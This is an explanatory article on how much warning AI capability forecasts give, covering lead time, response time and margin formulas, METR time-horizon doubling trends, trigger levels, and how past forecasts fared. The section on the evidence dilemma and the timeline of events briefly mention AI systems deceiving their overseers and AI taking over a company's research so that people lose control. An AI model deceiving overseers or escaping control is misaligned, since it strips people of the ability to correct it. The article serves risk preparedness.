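# AI capability forecasts as warnings: how much notice they give and how long a response takes

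## What it means for a warning to come in time

A capability forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do something they cannot do yet. Some forecasts serve as warnings that AI will soon be able to help people cause serious harm. Companies, governments and the public can then prepare, if they have enough time.

Suppose forecasters expect that in 18 months a leading AI model will be able to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Hospitals could protect themselves by replacing their oldest software, but that would take 24 months. Even if the forecast is exactly right and hospitals start the day they hear it, they will finish six months after the model gains this ability, so the warning comes too late for this response.

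### What the forecast is about

A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a stated danger becomes serious if safeguards stay as they are. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind set the threshold at the point where access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools. They expect thresholds to move because society adapts as AI improves. For example, the same model would pose less danger to a hospital that has new software.

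Companies attach *if-then commitments* to such thresholds, promising to take a stated measure if a stated capability appears. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, gives the example of a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer must then ensure that consumers can't easily get such help from it, and must delay deployment or development if necessary.

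The date when a model crosses a threshold depends on where the threshold is set, and companies set theirs differently. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the wording of three companies' policies on cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, such as automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm to expect. A model can therefore reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's, so two forecasters who agree about the pace of AI could still give different dates. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold, so there was no crossing to forecast.

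Forecasters often use *trend extrapolation* to estimate when a capability will reach the threshold. They measure how the capability has grown and extend that trend until it gets there. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that this method assumes the trend will continue, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Forecasters usually measure the speed of growth by the *doubling time*, which is how long the measured capability takes to double.

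The best-known capability measure in such trends is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The testing organisation METR found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and Sarma and colleagues noted early in 2026 that the pace might be increasing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and uses it to find the task length at which the chance is 50%.

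This number measures how hard a task is, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person or may keep running for longer than two hours. "Half the time" is an average across tasks, and the success rate on a single task can be very different. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR (2026) also warns that people cannot simply delegate every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. So to date a danger, a forecaster also has to judge which horizon, in which kind of work and at what reliability, corresponds to it. An error in that judgement shifts the date even if the trend holds.

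### Lead time, delay and response time

The *lead time* is the time between a usable warning and the crossing of the threshold. The *response time* is the time between the decision to respond and the moment the response works. For the hospitals, that moment comes when the new software is running, which may be long after someone approves the budget. Some time also goes by before anyone decides anything. The *observation and decision delay* is the time lost between a capability existing, testers measuring and reporting it, and someone deciding to act. What is left over is the *margin*:

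**margin = lead time − observation and decision delay − response time**

Whether a warning comes in time depends on the response. A response is in time if its margin is at least zero. If the hospitals need three months to decide, their margin is 18 − 3 − 24 = −9 months, so the warning comes too late. Cutting the old machines off from the internet might take only 12 months, which would give a margin of 18 − 3 − 12 = 3 months.

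No month should be counted twice. If the 18 months start when the forecast is published, the testing and writing are already done, so only the time for deciding should be subtracted. If they start when the newest model in the forecasters' data was created, the time for testing and publication should be subtracted too. METR typically takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a single model, may publish the result much later, and never measures some notable models.

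Tests can also miss a crossing that has already happened. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They place danger on a single scale and take as their estimate the highest level that any test has shown an AI to reach. In the model, an AI never passes a test above its real level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests have the same sensitivity *k* everywhere on the scale, and the AI is a distance *d* past the threshold, then

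**chance that testers have detected the crossing = 1 − e^(−kd)**

When the AI crosses the threshold, *d* is zero and so is the chance of detection. The chance reaches one half when the AI is about 0.69/*k* past the threshold, so doubling the tests' sensitivity halves the overshoot. These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of real tests, but they show why a test that looks only for the crossing gives a poor warning. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the dangerous level and within some distance of it. The *trigger level*, the capability level at which a response must start to be ready in time, is somewhere below the threshold.

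Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a similar timing condition for a series of changes to AI:

**τ(capability) < τ(response)**

The left side is the typical interval between consequential changes to the AI systems in use, and the right side is the time people need to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. When the inequality holds, the next change arrives before people have dealt with the last one. Sienicki and Sienicki add that this mismatch does not by itself show that safeguards are inadequate, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and a developer can postpone deployment until a response is ready. They see cause for concern when consequential changes repeatedly go into use before anyone can assess or constrain them.

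One condition can hold without the other. If important changes arrive every four months and a response takes six, Sienicki and Sienicki's inequality holds, but a response to a threshold 18 months away still has plenty of margin. A negative margin is the more worrying sign, because the definition of a capability threshold already accounts for existing safeguards. However, the strength of that sign depends on how well the threshold is placed, and a different, faster response may still cover the gap.

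### Which event the warning refers to

A forecast of "in 18 months" is incomplete without an event. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on recent forecasts, lists several events that people have in mind when they discuss AI timelines, from the development of a system with particular capabilities to the death of everyone. Five events matter for judging a warning.

The capability first appears inside a company, and outsiders may know little about it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Government institutes had no way to track AI systems that companies used only in their own research, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025).

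The company may then release the model, and how it does so affects the danger. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor that equals 1 if the public can use the model through the company's servers, is less than 1 if the company restricts access, and can exceed 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its protections. The capability may become widely available even later, when many developers offer it or people can run it themselves. The period between a capability first appearing in leading models and becoming widely available is the *adaptation buffer*.

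Harm is a separate event, which may follow release quickly, come before it if someone steals the model, or never happen. The last event is what Mowshowitz calls the point of no return, after which people can in practice no longer change the outcome. He expects them to lose that ability gradually, so the "point" is a simplification.

The hospital example shows how much the choice matters. The dates below are invented, except for the original 18 months. The last column allows three months for the decision and 24 for the new software.

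| Event | Lead time | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists inside a company | 18 months | −9 months |
| The company releases the model | 22 months | −5 months |
| The first serious harm occurs | 26 months | −1 month |
| The capability is widely available | 32 months | +5 months |

The table has no row for the point of no return because a capability trend doesn't give a date for it. It could come before release, if AI systems take over a company's research and people lose control of them, or it could never come.

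The notice a warning gives should be measured up to the event that the response has to precede. Protection against theft must work by the time there is a model worth stealing, and software that defends hospitals against criminals must be in place before criminals can use the model. Sarma and colleagues draw a similar but broader distinction between a capability existing, its use in products and workflows, and its measurable effects on society, and they note that each implies a different lead time. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. For security, Sarma and colleagues would start from the earliest stage, because a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern once it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. Policies for workers can follow observed effects on jobs. Even there,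 they warn, governments need years to set up the funding and retraining that such policies require.

There are four kinds of response. Developers can build safeguards into a model and secure it against theft or misuse. Governments can pass laws or issue orders, though major legislation typically takes years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers can also pause development or deployment, which, unlike the other responses, lengthens the lead time. Society can adapt, as the hospitals do, so that the same capability causes less damage.

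### Accurate dates and useful warnings

The hospitals' forecast was accurate but useless as a warning to replace the software. If the forecasters had given 30 months' notice and the crossing had come after 40, they would have been wrong by ten months, but the hospitals would have finished with time to spare, having spent the money earlier than necessary. If the crossing had come after 28 months, the hospitals would still have finished a month ahead. An error in the date makes a response late only if AI arrives early by more than the margin between the notice given and the time the response takes.

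If developers pause because of a warning, the crossing comes later than forecast, and the forecasters look mistaken even though their warning was useful. Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may instead speed up development. They also explain that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular measure would change that chance. They note that AI passed professional examinations and exhausted difficult tests without any single result changing policy dramatically, so there is little reason to expect an automatic reaction to future milestones.

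Officials who do want to act face an "evidence dilemma", a term that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes from an international scientific report. Measures taken early, on limited evidence, may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. Waiting reduces the margin because it adds to the observation and decision delay, and it can use up the months that the response needs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies this to loss of control over AI, where the risk may become clear too late to complete the technical and institutional work if progress is extremely rapid and AI systems deceive their overseers.

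This is a good argument for starting slow responses on weaker evidence than quick ones would need. It does not justify every precaution, because acting early has drawbacks too. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that favour large companies over start-ups and restrictions that hamper defensive uses of AI. Hospitals that rush to replace their software because of a poor forecast have less to spend on patients.

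## Calculating lead time from a capability trend

To calculate lead time from a trend, a forecaster needs to know the current capability level of the best models, the threshold level, and how fast the models are improving. For time horizons, METR's tests provide the current level and the rate of improvement, but the forecaster has to choose the threshold.

### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks that take a skilled person between one second and 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to get a program for testing trading strategies to run 30 times faster. Software scores every answer, so each task needs a result that a computer can check.

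Professionals made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. The researchers had no successful times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

Each model attempted each task about eight times. The curve that Kwa and colleagues fitted to the results amounts to:

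**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, *t/h* is 1 and the chance of success is 50%. The horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50%. If it is five times shorter, a model with a ten-hour horizon for 50% success succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 50-hour tasks.

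The last step is to plot the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a vertical scale where every doubling takes up the same height. If the points lie close to a straight line, growth is exponential, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds and its o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes, which is nearly 12 doublings in about six years. The seven-month doubling time comes from this line. The exact estimate was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

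Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than they trust any single model's horizon. A set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon, which shifts the trend line up but barely changes its slope.

### Faster doublings since 2023

The seven-month doubling time no longer fits the recent trend. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the test set to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days (about six and a half months), but it was 131 days (about four months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days (about three months) for those released since 2024.

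In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because it considered measurements above 16 hours on the old set unreliable.

The drop from four months to 3.6 may not mean that progress sped up during 2026, because 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is within the January estimate's confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for models since 2023. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR measured mostly the same models on the old and new tasks, but the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set and 131 on the new. The evidence for a break with the seven-month trend is stronger, because the doubling time for models since 2024 was much shorter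 than seven months on both sets (109 days on the old and 89 on the new).

However, a steady doubling time does not necessarily mean steady gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and estimated how hard each task is for an AI. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder. Outside that range, difficulty rises by about the same amount with each doubling of task length. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore requires a much smaller gain in ability than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

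Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their result means that some of the speed since 2023 may have come from the easy stretch, because GPT-4 started that period at about four minutes. Later growth suggests that this was not the main cause. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released early in 2025, had a horizon of one hour. By November 2026 the horizon had reached 27 hours, which is almost five doublings in about 21 months, or roughly one every four and a half months. All of that growth was above the easy stretch, though METR used different tasks to measure the two horizons.

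### From doublings to months

Starting from 27 hours, one doubling gives 54 hours, two give 108 and three give 216. A threshold of 167 hours, which is a month of full-time work, therefore lies between the second doubling and the third. The base-2 logarithm, written log₂, gives the exact number of doublings: log₂(167/27) is 2.6. Multiplying by the time that each doubling takes gives the lead time:

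**lead time = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current level)**

The table applies the formula to a work-month and a work-year. Both thresholds are purely illustrative.

| Threshold | Doublings from 27 hours | Lead time if doubling takes 3.6 months | Lead time if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 18.4 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

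A work-year is 12 times as long as a work-month, but the lead time for a work-year threshold is only a little more than twice that for a work-month threshold. When growth is exponential, setting a much higher threshold adds surprisingly little lead time.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and projected that models would reach a work-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Counting from November 2026, models would get there in September 2027 at the table's faster rate and in June 2028 at its slower one. So even if growth immediately returned to its old pace, models would reach a work-month horizon at the start of the original range.

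These dates are slightly too late, because METR's trend uses release dates and the count should start when the 27-hour model was released. Protection against theft has to work before a model is released, so the lead time for it is even shorter.

### When a response has to start

The same formula, turned around, gives the trigger level. A response that takes 24 months must begin when the lead time is still 24 months. Setting the lead time equal to the response time and solving for the current level gives:

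**trigger level = threshold × 2^(−response time / doubling time)**

If a response takes 24 months and the capability doubles every 3.6 months, the capability will double 6.7 times during the response, so the response must start when models are at about 1% of the threshold. If the capability doubles every seven months, it will double only 3.4 times, and the response can wait until models are at about 9%.

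| Response time | Trigger level if doubling takes 3.6 months | Trigger level if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 31% of the threshold | 55% |
| 12 months | 10% | 30% |
| 24 months | 1% | 9% |
| 36 months | 0.1% | 3% |

For a work-year threshold, the trigger level of 1% is about 20 hours. Public models have passed that level, which is consistent with the 22-month lead time, since a 24-month response that started now would finish two months late. At the slower rate, the trigger level would be about 186 hours, and plenty of time would remain.

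The exponent should also include the observation and decision delay, so the formula for the hospitals should use 27 months instead of 24. At the faster rate, that lowers the trigger for a work-year threshold from about 20 hours to 11.

Trigger levels this low are awkward to use. A model at 1% of the threshold may fail at anything resembling the dangerous task, so officials would have to start an expensive programme based on the trend alone.

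### If the doublings themselves get shorter

Both formulas assume that every doubling takes equally long. Suppose instead that the next one takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last: 3.24 months, then 2.9, then 2.6, and so on. For *n* doublings, the total is:

**lead time = first doubling time × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1**

The work-year is 6.2 doublings away, so it arrives in about 17 months instead of 22. The work-month is closer, and its arrival moves only from 9.5 months to 8.7. The shortening builds up over more doublings when a threshold is further away, so the longest estimated lead times shrink the most. If doubling times do shorten, trigger levels from the constant formula would be too high, and responses would start too late.

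This kind of trend can't continue indefinitely. Any number of doublings would fit into 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite on a particular date. The calculation is reasonable for a handful of doublings but shouldn't be trusted near that date.

There is some evidence that the doubling time is shortening. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. At 185 days there are about two doublings a year, so the drop to 135 is a shortening of roughly 15% per doubling, more than in the example. But two years is a short record, and a single switch to a faster rate would look much the same as steady shortening. When METR compared curves for models up to March 2025, exponential growth fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date.

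The doubling time may keep getting shorter, depending on what is shortening it. One possible cause is AI that speeds up AI research. The doubling time could also get longer, and if each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the trend will reach a work-year in 29 months.

### Which errors matter most

An error in the doubling time affects every doubling between now and the threshold. If the true doubling time is half the estimate, the lead time for the work-year threshold falls from 22 months to 11. A factor-of-two error in the threshold shifts the date by only one doubling. For example, if the danger begins at 1,000 hours instead of 2,000, models cross the threshold 3.6 months earlier at the current rate. A factor-of-two error in the current level shifts the date by the same amount.

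A large enough error in the level can still matter more than an error in the speed. For the work-year, placing the threshold 8.6 times too high removes as much lead time as halving the doubling time. For the work-month, which is much closer, a factor of 2.5 is enough. Errors in the speed therefore generally matter more when the threshold is far away, and errors in the levels matter more when it is near.

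In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, and a 10% change would shift the forecast date for a one-work-year horizon by about two months. The horizons themselves were less certain. If the human times were off by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, shifting the date by about four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, which could also change the doubling time.

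The choice of period used to fit the trend changes the lead time more than any of these corrections. Starting from 27 hours, the 131-day doubling time that METR found for models since 2023 gives 27 months to a work-year, while the 89-day doubling time since 2024 gives 18 months. The confidence interval for the 131-day figure alone gives a range of 22 to 33 months. A forecaster can test the choice of period by fitting the trend only to older models and comparing its predictions with newer models' results. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of software economics that extends METR's trend to the same two thresholds, includes such a check but cautions that a good match with past results cannot validate the future path.

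The current level is hardest to measure for the newest models, because few tasks are long enough to test them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The human times for long tasks are also mostly estimates. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR had measured them for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and most of the times for such tasks in its November set are estimates too.

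The required reliability changes the threshold more predictably. If a danger begins only when a model succeeds 80% of the time, the model will reach that threshold later than its 50% time horizon implies. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) put the delay at two doublings, which was 14 months at the old rate of seven months per doubling. At 3.6 months per doubling, the delay is about seven months.

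### Which horizon is dangerous

Nobody has established which time horizon makes a model dangerous. A work-month and a work-year are convenient amounts of human labour, and there is no evidence that a particular harm becomes possible at either.

A harmful project may consist of many short tasks rather than one long one. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up. By the same reasoning, a criminal whose attack consists of many short, independent attempts may need only a model with a short time horizon. Someone who can't split the work, because each step depends on what went wrong in the last one, needs a model with a longer horizon. The reliability required also varies, because a hacker can often try again after a failure, while a person assembling a weapon may not be able to.

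The hours also depend on whose time METR measures. The people it times usually start a task without knowing the project, as a new employee would. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. A threshold of "one month of expert work" could therefore correspond to very different levels on METR's scale, depending on whether the expert already knows the project. A 5- to 18-fold difference equals two to four doublings, or 8 to 15 months at the current rate.

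The gap is larger still for work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's scale with data that OpenAI and Google published about their models' performance on real tasks. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If a danger requires a model to handle ordinary, messy work, a gap of that size would delay it by about 18 months at the current rate. The delay could be longer, because Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR-based extrapolations implied. The comparison sets a reconstructed benchmark score against company data from different tasks, so it is stronger evidence of a large gap than of the exact 33-fold figure.

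METR's tasks mostly cover software-related work. In other domains, it has found similar exponential trends at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several factors of ten. Each factor of ten shifts the date when the trend crosses a threshold by 3.3 doublings, or a year at the current rate. A forecast about cyberattacks can use the software trend fairly directly, but one about biological weapons would need a horizon for laboratory work, which could be much shorter or longer than 27 hours.

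The rate of progress on one measure may not apply to other capabilities either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Companies have trained models specifically for these subjects, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have accelerated as much where answers are harder to check.

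METR included some work of that kind in its November 2026 tests. It asked models to design new tests of AI that its own researchers could use, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models are still improving, as Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" and the models of a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. For a danger that depends mainly on this kind of judgement, forecasters do not yet have a doubling time to put into the formula.

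## How much notice past forecasts and tests have given

A lead time calculated from a trend is a forecast, so anyone can later compare it with what happened. Most capability forecasts scored since 2025 implied more notice than there was. Some implied less, and tests of AI have added their own delays.

### A forecast for the end of 2026

In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

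Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Going from five hours to 12 takes 1.3 doublings. The lead-time formula gives about eight months for that at slightly less than two doublings a year, the pace Cotra started from, and five months at one doubling every four months. Even a forecaster who had picked the faster trend would have expected twice as much notice as there was.

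Some of this gap may be measurement error. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and a true value near the low end would mean almost no progress since Opus 4.5. Cotra put more weight on the results for individual tasks. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it was still possible to measure them.

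In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is within three weeks' growth of the January median but nearly seven months' growth short of the March guess. The comparison is imperfect because METR had switched to harder tasks, and a model might have a longer horizon on the old kind. Still, one model's surprising result, with a very wide interval, probably didn't justify moving the forecast by two doublings.

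### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a year and a half of forecasts from several groups. The general public underestimated AI progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. If you had assumed that what they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months, you would have done pretty well.

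| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon for 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
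| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's August 2025 FrontierMath forecast was more bullish than most, but it still implied that models would need more than four years to solve nearly all the problems. They took 13 months. If that score had been a danger threshold, a two-year response begun at the time of the forecast would have seemed to have plenty of time but would have finished 11 months late.

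The largest miss was also in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the stature of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

Todd gives two main reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Todd had also misread benchmark scores. When a capability grows exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who adds the same number of points each year will underestimate later gains. After correcting both mistakes in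 late 2025, Todd forecast more accurately.

Forecasts for a single year had a better record. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research tasks. Their worst miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they were 20 percentage points too low. Anyone using that forecast to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks would have expected less capable AI.

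These scores cover a short period of fast progress and mostly concern tests and revenue. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Forecasts of what models can do have therefore needed more correction than forecasts of their economic effects.

### Two very different sets of dates

Forecasters still disagree by decades about the longer term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an April and May 2026 survey about AI that anyone can buy, outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was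 2047.

The same panel's near-term answers are some reason to discount those dates. The median expert expected models to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. When the survey began, the longest published time horizon at that success rate was 1.5 hours, 2.4 doublings short of eight. Even if models reached eight hours at the start of 2030, each doubling would have taken more than 18 months, while METR had never found a long-run doubling time much above seven months. The 2050 date is for a much broader milestone, though, and forecasters who underestimate the pace of progress on software tests could still be right about every office job.

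The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much earlier dates. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with actual events and estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast. At that pace, a development the scenario placed 24 months away would take about 37 months.

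The components varied a lot. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, was 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%. A month later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%, which would shorten the 37 months to 27–34.

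The group's own dates moved more. One milestone it forecasts is the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table gives two authors' median dates for this milestone and roughly how much notice each date left at the time.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Notice | Lifland's median | Notice |
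|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | 46 months | Early 2032 | 74 months |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | 26 months | Mid-2030 | 50 months |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | 15 months | January 2030 | 41 months |

Between January and August, a span of seven months, the notice given by Kokotajlo's forecasts shrank by 31 months. A 24-month response begun in January would have finished 22 months before the date forecast at that time. If begun in April, it would have finished two months before the new forecast date, and if begun in August, nine months after the latest one.

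*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the change in April. Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to four and, impressed by Opus 4.6, had lowered the horizon required for an Automated Coder, at 80% success, from three years of work to one. At four months per doubling, the second change alone removes about six months of notice. Both uncertain inputs to the lead-time formula, the speed and the threshold, had changed in ways that shorten the notice.

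The November revision concerned a later milestone, the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down by a substantial amount. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main reason was METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Three months earlier, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model.

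Nobody knows yet whether the November dates are right. The revisions show that careful forecasters can move a date by a year or more within one quarter, a shift as long as some responses take. Lifland and colleagues published the November update quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors, so the dates could move again.

Forecast dates can also change direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) reports that *AI 2027*'s forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, but that everyone in its sample who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision, so a long run of changes in one direction can be a sign of reacting too slowly. However, these forecasters were all looking at much the same evidence, so their agreement means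 less than it seems to. An official who slowed preparations in late 2025 because the dates were moving later would have lost time just before they moved earlier.

### Forecasts that came too early

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the most prominent public predictions about AI. Five had come due by August 2026. The prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The four that failed were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site deliberately picks the loudest claims, so its failure rate of four in five shouldn't be applied to forecasts in general.

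Some forecasts predict a capability only a few months too soon. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours that month, and METR's estimates passed eight hours in February 2026, six months after the suggested date.

In biology, forecasts and tests have erred in both directions about roughly the same danger. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 top forecasters for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. The median expert had put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths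 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level on the test. By the experts' own estimates, then, the risk had increased fivefold about five years earlier than expected.

A later experiment tested whether AI helps beginners do the physical work. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks that matter for reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete all three tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of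 40%.

A model can evidently match experts at answering questions about laboratory work without making novices good at doing it. A threshold based on the written test was therefore crossed years early, but one based on novices' success had not been crossed as of mid-2025. The results do not show how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills. Newer models may help novices more, although forecasters who had seen the results expected success with AI to reach only 11% by 2030.

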